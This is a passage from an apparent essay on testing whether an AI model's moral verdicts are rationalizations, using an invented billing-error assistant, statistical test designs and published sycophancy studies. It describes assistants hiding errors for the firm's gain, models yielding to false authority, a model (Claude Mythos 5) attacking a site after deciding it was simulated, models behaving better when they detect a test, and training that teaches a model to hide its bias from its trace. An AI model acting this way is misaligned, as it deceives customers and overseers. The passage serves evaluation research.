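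These figures ignore sampling error, but they show how much we can infer about an individual from a group result. A philosopher who endorsed the doctrine in the second comparison should seriously suspect that the order influenced her. She might still have endorsed it in either order, and the percentages alone can't settle the matter.

An evaluator can put the same model through both orders, which is hard to do with a person who remembers the first. The calculation then applies to runs of the model instead of people. If the printer firm's assistant concludes "need not tell" in 70% of runs when the firm pays the refund and 28% when an insurer does, then at least 60% of the "need not tell" verdicts in the firm-pays runs depended on who paid. The calculation can't show whether the verdict in a particular trace was one of them.

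Someone who passes one test may fail another. Schwitzgebel notes that a philosopher who is unaffected by order effects could still be sensitive to mood, a bad smell or the person they are talking to. Even a 20% chance that each judgment is unstable matters when a conclusion rests on several. If it rests on five, and the instabilities are independent, the chance that all are stable is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

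### "You only believe that because ..."

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining where the belief came from. In 2006 Sharon Street argued that natural selection shaped people's values. She argued that this is a problem for anyone who thinks moral truths are independent of what people value, because there is little reason to expect selection to have favoured beliefs that match such truths. In 2010 Roger White discussed a more general form of the challenge, in which the influence on a belief could be anything unconnected with its truth.

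Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* replies that the debunker's demand can be read in two ways. The first is that people should give up their moral beliefs unless they have good reason, independent of all those beliefs, to think them true. A similar demand would require people to give up their perceptual beliefs too, because nobody can defend those without relying on perception. The second is that people should give up their moral beliefs if they have good reason to think them mistaken. But to show that evolution led people to mistaken moral beliefs, the debunker needs some idea of which moral beliefs are correct. And if we may assume, for example, that pain is bad and that parents should care for their children, then evolution seems to have led people to some correct beliefs.

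"You only think that because your developer trained you to" is a debunking argument that applies to every verdict a model gives, including the correct ones. To make a useful accusation of rationalization, a critic has to name an influence that would have pushed the model towards this verdict whether or not the verdict was right. The user's approval is such an influence, but training in general isn't, because good training could also teach a model to notice what matters.

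Identifying an influence doesn't settle whether it is irrelevant. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that philosophers who refuse to push the man are often rationalizing an emotional reaction. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist*, pushing him by hand was rated 5.3 on average. Some participants read Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops him onto the track, and they rated this 4.5. Physical contact apparently made the act seem worse, by roughly as much as the order of the scenarios changed the ratings of Switch.

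The two influences are similar in size, but only one is indisputably a distortion. Hardly anyone would defend judging a killing by whether another story came before it, while some people would defend giving weight to physical contact with the victim. *The Normative Significance of Cognitive Science Reconsidered* (2020) argues against Greene that showing a judgment is sensitive to some factor is not enough to undermine it. The finding would undermine the judgment if people were treating the factor as a reason and we had independent grounds for thinking it morally irrelevant.

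### What the other criteria assume

All the criteria for spotting rationalization need some assumption of this kind, though some need much less than others:

| Criterion | What an evaluator has to assume | How widely people share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | The edited feature has no moral weight | Almost universally for a surname, far less for family ties |
| Scrutiny | The same defect counts equally against arguments for opposite verdicts | Almost universally |
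| Direction | The gain is no evidence for the verdict, and honest changes wouldn't all favour the same side | Widely for the first part, much less for the second |
| Stability | Repetition and the order of options don't matter, or the later conditions are better for judging | Almost universally for repetition and order, less for what counts as better conditions |

Judging by direction relies on the largest hidden assumption, because an evaluator can't tell whether the printer firm's assistant starts out too strict without some view of what firms owe their customers. Adding cases in which the firm undercharged a customer reduces the problem, since the evaluator then needs to assume only that firms and customers should get the same treatment.

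Judging scrutiny requires the smallest assumption about the right answer, at least when the evaluator uses a swap test. It is harder to agree on how suspicious someone should be of a surprising conclusion, because that depends on what they already have good reason to believe about morality.

A test can be useful in a dispute as long as both sides accept it before they see the result, even though an assumption they share can be wrong. The two evaluators who disagree about the rabbits could agree in advance that the assistant's verdict shouldn't depend on whether the rabbits' fear is described before or after the shampoo's benefits. If it did, both evaluators would have reason to distrust the verdict, including the one who likes it.

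### Judging reasoning by its conclusion

Tests like these concern how a model reasons. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) similarly proposes norms for AI reasoning that specify "procedures, not conclusions". It favours a "Liberal" constitution, which protects the conditions under which people can argue about what good reasoning is, over a "Platonic" one, which defines correct reasoning and measures models against it.

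That suits disputes like the one about rabbits, but fair procedures don't guarantee that a model started from reasonable premises. A model could check both sides evenly, ignore who benefits and give the same answer in every order, and still conclude that a hospital should kill a patient for his organs.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values is a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. The constitution mostly avoids such rules. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes how the first version, from 2023, consisted of short, rigid instructions. The current version is meant to cultivate good judgment instead. A model that relies on judgment needs a way to detect when that judgment is failing, and an appalling conclusion is one of the easiest signs to recognize.

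The case for such a rule is partly arithmetic, because how much trust a seemingly flawless argument deserves depends heavily on its conclusion. Suppose a model considers 10,000 arguments for acts that almost everyone regards as terrible, and 10 of them are sound. If it spots the flaw in 90% of the unsound ones, the 10 sound arguments and 999 unsound ones will seem flawless to it. An argument that seems flawless then has about a 1% chance of being sound (10/1,009). If the model spotted 99% of flaws, the chance would still be only about 9%. For everyday conclusions, where perhaps half of the arguments are sound, spotting 90% of flaws would be enough to raise the chance to about 91%.

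G. E. Moore reasoned similarly about scepticism. He was more certain that he had hands than he was of any premise in an argument that nobody can know such things. Likewise, people can be more certain that it is wrong to torture a child for fun than they are of any premise in a clever argument that it isn't. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false, so confidence that the conclusion is false is a reason to doubt the premises, even before anyone has found the faulty one. Experiments in physics have overturned some firm common-sense beliefs, but a model that argues itself into an atrocity within one trace usually has no new evidence.

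Models also face people who want them to reach terrible conclusions. Someone seeking help with an attack can keep rewording an argument until it works. If each version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading the model, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 versions will succeed. A rule triggered by the conclusion doesn't require the model to find the flaw in each new version.

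The weakness of this rule is that the values people share may be wrong, as they were when abolition seemed extreme. Its results therefore depend on when it is applied. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite Kant's claims that people may freely kill children born outside marriage, because such children are outside the law's protection, and that women and servants should not vote. Today the rule would count against both claims. In the 1790s it would presumably have counted against the first, but the second would have passed because most people agreed with it.

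The rule's drawbacks depend on which shared values it refers to. In 1780, a rule based on established practices would have protected slavery, whereas one based on basic values, such as opposition to cruelty, would have required more justification from slavery's defenders than from the Quakers who opposed it. A developer should therefore state the values at that basic level. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a constitution favouring judgment over rules can in principle cope better with changing circumstances. That is plausible, but a model's judgment comes from training on what people have written and approved of, so the model may be slow to identify a wrong that hardly anyone objects to.

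The rule also misses small excuses, which probably make up most rationalization. Keeping quiet about a $400 billing error because a message might confuse the customer isn't shocking by any widely shared value. A rule about conclusions is better suited to rare and terrible mistakes, but tests that vary who gains can catch the printer firm's assistant.

### What a model may conclude and what it may do

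A developer can reduce the rule's drawbacks by separating thought from action. A model could argue that a common practice is deeply wrong, or admit that it can't find the flaw in a disturbing argument, while still acting within limits that most people accept. People could then examine the argument over months or years. This would delay action on sound arguments, but it would keep a model from harming people by acting on a flawed argument it found convincing.

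The separation works better if it treats refusing differently from intervening. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) finds the constitution's treatment of conscientious objection its most striking feature, because it encourages Claude to refuse when Claude's values are at stake. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. A mistaken refusal usually leaves the user to find help elsewhere, whereas a mistaken intervention may do irreversible harm. In Huck Finn's position, a model allowed to refuse but not to intervene could refuse to turn Jim in, but it probably couldn't tell the lie that saved him. The policy can therefore prevent the right action even when the model's moral judgment is better than that of everyone around it.

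The line between thinking and acting is also less clear for a model than for a philosopher. A model's words can do harm, for example if it tells a distressed user that it has found a good argument for revenge. Continuing as usual can do harm too. If the printer firm's assistant concludes that its instructions cheat customers but keeps closing accounts, the customers still lose their money. The assistant should at least stop and tell someone who can change the instructions.

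Finally, a model can avoid the alarming moral conclusion, as Claude Mythos 5 did by deciding that the site it attacked was probably simulated. Developers who want to use a model's conclusions as warnings should therefore include conclusions about facts as well as morals. They should also have the model check with a person whenever only a convenient belief about the facts makes a forbidden act seem harmless.

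## How would one test a single change of verdict?

Return to the overcharged customer who asked the printer firm not to contact her again. Her request is a respectable reason for the assistant to change its verdict to "need not tell", but silence also saves the firm $400. To find out which of the two changed the verdict, an evaluator could combine the criteria in six steps:

1. Before running anything, write down that "need not tell" is the convenient verdict and that the firm is the party that gains from it.
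2. Run the original case 40 times to measure the noise.
3. Vary the customer's request and the firm's gain separately, and run each version 40 times.
4. Turn the argument round. Replace her request with one to hear about every billing error, make both notes two years old, and count how often the assistant objects that the note is out of date.
5. Ask again in new conversations, with the gain removed in a different way. If an insurer paid the refund in step 3, a previous owner of the firm could pay it here.
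6. Assess the reasoning trace.

Someone has to read the trace before the test to find the stated reason. But an evaluator who already finds that reason convincing may explain away awkward results, so the trace should be assessed only after the results are in. That assessment still matters, because a trace that openly cites the firm's $400 shows bias but not rationalization.

The noise measurement should come from the same case, since some verdicts change much more often than others. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited Reddit posts, models changed 54% of the verdicts that had blamed nobody, but only 9% of those that had blamed the other party. If 28 of the assistant's 40 runs end in "need not tell", two runs will give different verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a different verdict on one rerun means very little.

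The assistant should also get some easy cases right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* includes versions of its scenarios in which the authorities and everyone affected favour the same option. At the printer firm, the assistant should conclude "need not tell" if the April credit is on the account, and "must tell" if the customer has asked whether her bill was right. If it gets these wrong, the evaluator can't tell bias from incompetence.

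### Four versions of one case

Step 3 is the core of the procedure. The table uses invented results for three assistants to show how many of 40 runs end in "need not tell".

| Version | Follows the gain | Follows the request | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays, request on file | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Insurer pays, request on file | 9 | 26 | 9 |
| Firm pays, no request | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| Insurer pays, no request | 6 | 5 | 6 |

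An evaluator who only reran the original case would get 28 out of 40 from all three assistants, perhaps with identical traces. The other versions of the case show that the assistants reach that verdict in different ways.

The effect of the gain is the average difference it makes with and without the request. For the assistant that follows the gain:

Gain: ½ × [(28 − 9) + (24 − 6)] / 40 = 46 percentage points

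Request: ½ × [(28 − 24) + (9 − 6)] / 40 = 9 percentage points

For the assistant that follows the request, the same calculation gives 5 points for the gain and 53 for the request.

If p is the share of "need not tell" verdicts in each version, the standard error of either effect is half the square root of the sum of the four values of p(1 − p)/40. Here that is about 7 points, so a rough 95% range extends 13 points either way. The gain effect of 46 points and the request effect of 53 are clearly real. The two small effects could be zero, but they could also be around 20 points, so the test can't be used to show that an assistant ignores money. Halving the standard error would take 160 runs of each version.

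Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula makes such ranges too narrow when there are few data points. In their simulations, its 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 data points. For the large gain effect, their Bayesian alternative, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, gives a range of about 31 to 57 points, close to the usual formula's 33 to 60. The choice of method matters more when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If none of 40 runs ended in "need not tell", the usual formula would give an error of zero, while the Wilson interval, another method they recommend, would run from 0% to about 9%.

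Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against removing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. On a simple true-or-false question, a model that gives one answer 60% of the time would give it every time at temperature zero. If the assistant that follows the gain behaved similarly, its counts of 28 and 24 would both become 40, and its counts of 9 and 6 would both become 0. Its answers would then seem to depend only on the gain, with no effect from the request.

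### What the patterns mean

Removing the request while the firm still pays corresponds to Schwitzgebel and Ellis's Test A, and removing the gain while the request stays on file corresponds to their Test B.

The assistant that follows the gain drops from 28 to only 24 without the request, but to 9 without the gain. Its verdict depends more on the gain than on the request, its stated reason, which suggests rationalization. The assistant that follows the request drops from 28 to 7 without the request, but only to 26 without the gain, as one would expect from reconsideration.

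The assistant that needs both shows why the evaluator should look at all four counts. The request adds 50 points when the firm pays and only 8 when an insurer does, so the assistant accepts the request as a sufficient reason mainly when the firm benefits, much as Dana accepted the wet newspapers. The average effects, 29 points for the request and 26 for the gain, don't show this difference and might suggest that the assistant weighs the two about equally. An evaluator who ran only Test A would clear this assistant, because its verdict depends on having the excuse.

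Even the reassuring pattern doesn't show that the request justifies silence. The assistant might follow any note that favours silence. The evaluator can test this by replacing the request with a clerk's note marking the account "no letter needed", which also favours silence but adds nothing about what the customer wants. If the assistant stays silent just as often with that note, it is suggestible. If only the request has this effect, people still have to decide whether a customer who wants no more letters would want to miss one about $400.

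Step 4 can support the diagnosis. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when the firm pays, the assistant objects to the old note in 22 of 40 runs if the note favours telling, but in only 4 of 40 if the note favours silence. The gap is 45 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9. If the gap nearly disappears when an insurer pays instead, the gain probably affected how closely the assistant examined the note.

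### Experiments that come close

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) has the nearest published design, which varies evidence and pressure separately in 36 cases. In one, a model judges whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The evidence is a laboratory culture showing harmful bacteria, and the pressure is a clinic director's demand for a prescription before the holidays, which has no bearing on the illness.

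They scored movement towards the favoured conclusion on a scale from −1 to 1. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to oppose or support a claim, evidence moved it by 0.35 and pressure by 0.12. When it had to recommend an action in the same cases, evidence moved it by −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, and pressure by 0.18. Each version ran only three times per case, so the estimates are rough. They are still a good reason to test what the printer firm's assistant does with the account as well as what it concludes.

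Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, also found that a model's answers and actions can respond differently to pressure. They tested seven models under pressure from users, both on factual questions and in a customer-support job. Five never changed an account for an unverified customer, although some of those five readily gave up correct answers.

Guo and Cui's results also depended on the comparison version. The measured effect of pressure on Qwen3-8B's recommended actions was 0.26 against a neutral message, in which the director only asked to hear the final decision. It was −0.04 against a message that encouraged good judgment, in which the director asked the panel to follow the record. The insurer version at the printer firm should therefore not mention that the insurer values accurate records, since that alone could prompt the assistant to tell the customer.

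The evaluator should also test pressure in both directions. In Guo and Cui's simulations, applying pressure towards only one side couldn't distinguish a model that followed the pressure from one whose answers shifted for some other reason. The evaluator could add a version in which the firm makes money if the customer is told, perhaps because a supplier pays the firm a bonus for every corrected bill. An assistant swayed by the firm's financial interest should then conclude "must tell" more often than when an insurer pays.

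In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models moral and factual questions and gave them nudges that contained no argument, such as a claim that experts or most people favour an answer. With strong nudges, models changed 37% of their moral answers whether the nudge pointed towards the benchmark's answer or away from it. On factual questions, they followed helpful nudges 40% of the time and misleading ones 32%.

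Kim and Flanigan's result is evidence that a nudge without an argument can change many moral verdicts. Their conclusion that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad goes too far, because before any nudge the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The benchmark's labels therefore had almost no connection with the models' initial verdicts, so nudges in either direction could be expected to work about equally well.

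In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models arguments about 78 moral dilemmas and compared the results with those from versions that only reminded the model of its earlier answer. When given an argument for a position far from its own, a model rarely adopted that position but still lost confidence in its original answer. Counting only "must tell" and "need not tell" could miss such a shift, so the evaluator should also ask for a rating from 1 to 7. None of these experiments both varies a moral argument and a gain separately and reruns each case often enough to diagnose a single verdict.

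### How the test can mislead

Changing who pays may change something morally relevant. For example, an insurance contract might require the firm to report errors, which would be a new reason to tell the customer. The assistant would then seem to be influenced by the firm's gain when it was responding to the contract. Step 5 helps rule this out because it has a previous owner pay for old refunds, which involves no insurance contract. If "need not tell" becomes equally rare whether the insurer or the previous owner pays, the contract is an unlikely explanation.

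The assistant may also supply the missing argument itself. With no request on file, it might still write that a departing customer probably doesn't want more letters. Suppose the request really raises the share of "need not tell" verdicts from 12.5% to 65%, but the assistant thinks of the same reason unprompted in 40% of the runs without the request. The share across all runs without the request would be 33.5% (0.6 × 12.5% + 0.4 × 65%), and the measured effect would fall from 52.5 points to 31.5. An honest assistant would then seem less responsive to its stated reason than it is. Adding a line to the file saying that the customer is happy to receive letters would prevent that guess, but it would also be a reason to tell her, so the evaluator should report results from that version separately.

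A model that notices it is being tested may behave better than usual. Guo and Cui told the models in their instructions that they were taking part in "a controlled model-behavior study". An evaluator at the printer firm should place the four versions among ordinary accounts, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

Finally, repeated runs show a tendency, but they don't settle whether the verdict in the evaluator's original run depended on the firm paying. By the same calculation as for the philosophers' order effects, the assistant that follows the gain gave 28 "need not tell" verdicts, of which at least 19, or 68%, depended on the firm paying. For the assistant that follows the request, at least 2 of 28 did.

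The evaluator can get closer to the original run by cutting the trace just before the verdict changed. The assistant then continues from there 40 times with the firm paying and 40 times with an insurer paying. A large difference in how often the verdict changes would suggest that the gain was still influencing the reasoning at that point. A small difference would be less informative, since the gain might already have shaped the text before the cut.

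Running one case 40 times also reveals little about how the assistant handles other cases. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model either always succeeded or always failed. Treating all the runs as independent made the error range about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems.

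The correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where R is the number of runs per problem and ρ measures how alike runs of the same problem are. At the reported typical ρ of 0.744, 40 runs of one problem give about as much information as 1.3 runs of different problems. Moral verdicts may vary more between runs, but a test meant to describe the assistant in general should still use most of its runs on new cases.

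### When several tests count as one

An assistant that passes three tests may be much more trustworthy than one that passes a single test, depending on whether the tests could all fail for the same reason.

Suppose a sound change of verdict passes each test 90% of the time, a rationalization passes 30% of the time, and the evaluator starts out thinking the two are equally likely. One pass raises the probability that the change was sound to 75%. If the tests were independent, three passes would raise it to 96%, because a sound change would pass all three 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and a rationalization 2.7% of the time (0.3³).

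Now suppose that all three tests remove the gain with the same sentence about an insurer, and that a rationalizing assistant recognizes this as a test 20% of the time and then behaves perfectly. Otherwise it passes each test 12.5% of the time, so its overall pass rate on any one test is still 30%. But its chance of passing all three is now:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125³) = 0.202

Three passes then raise the probability of a sound change to only 78% (0.729 / (0.729 + 0.202)). The second and third tests add three points, whereas independent tests would add 21. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because an assistant that recognizes one of them will recognize the rest. A test that removes the gain in a different way, or that changes the argument instead, would provide more evidence.

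Failing one test does not prove that a change of verdict was a rationalization. If each of five independent tests wrongly flags a sound change 5% of the time, a sound change has about a 23% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.95⁵). The evaluator should decide beforehand which result matters most and report every test, including the ones the assistant passed.

### What can be measured now?

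The table ranks the criteria from easiest to hardest to measure.

| Criterion | What an evaluator can count now | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How often the verdict repeats | Whether the later conditions are better for judging |
| Convenience | How far the verdict moves when somebody else gains | Whether the gain bears on what is right |
| Relevant features | How far it moves when a fact changes | Whether the fact matters, and how much |
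| Scrutiny | Objections to matched arguments on opposite sides | Whether the arguments really match |
| Faithfulness of the trace | How far the verdict moves when the trace changes | Whether the edited trace still makes sense |
| Coherence | Contradictions between verdicts and principles | Whether the assistant gave up the right judgment |

The tests are ranked by ease, not value. Stability is the easiest to measure but is weak evidence on its own. The convenience test is the best place to start because it is nearly as easy and bears directly on whether something distorted the verdict. Coherence is last because, although contradictions are simple to count, deciding which belief to give up is a hard problem that occupies much of moral philosophy.

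### Training a model to pass

A developer who found a large gain effect might train the assistant to reduce it. The simplest way for the assistant to succeed would be to conclude "must tell" in every case. This would reduce both its gain effect and its request effect to zero, so it would no longer take customers' requests into account. Training for consistency in moral argument has made a model steadier without making it less sycophantic.

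Instructions can have a similar effect. Basta and colleagues told models to change an answer only for reasons that survived a second check. When users falsely claimed authority, Llama 3.3 70B then gave in 11% of the time, down from 97%. When such users were right, it accepted the correction 38% of the time, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna resisted both kinds of user more often but did not get better at telling them apart.

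A model can also overcorrect. When Guo and Cui told Gemma3-12B to resist pressure, its probability ratings followed the pressure less on average but moved more overall, because some now moved in the opposite direction. An assistant trained to resist pressure might likewise tell customers about trivial errors just because the firm would have to pay for them. If it still favoured the firm in other cases, the opposite shifts could average out to near zero, and the average would not reveal the overcorrection.

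Developers should therefore reward the assistant for responding to good reasons as well as for ignoring the gain, and keep some kinds of gain out of training to use in later tests. They should be especially careful about rewarding the assistant for how its trace looks. If they penalized every trace that mentioned the firm's interest, the assistant could learn to stop mentioning that interest while still following it, which would turn an open bias into a rationalization.
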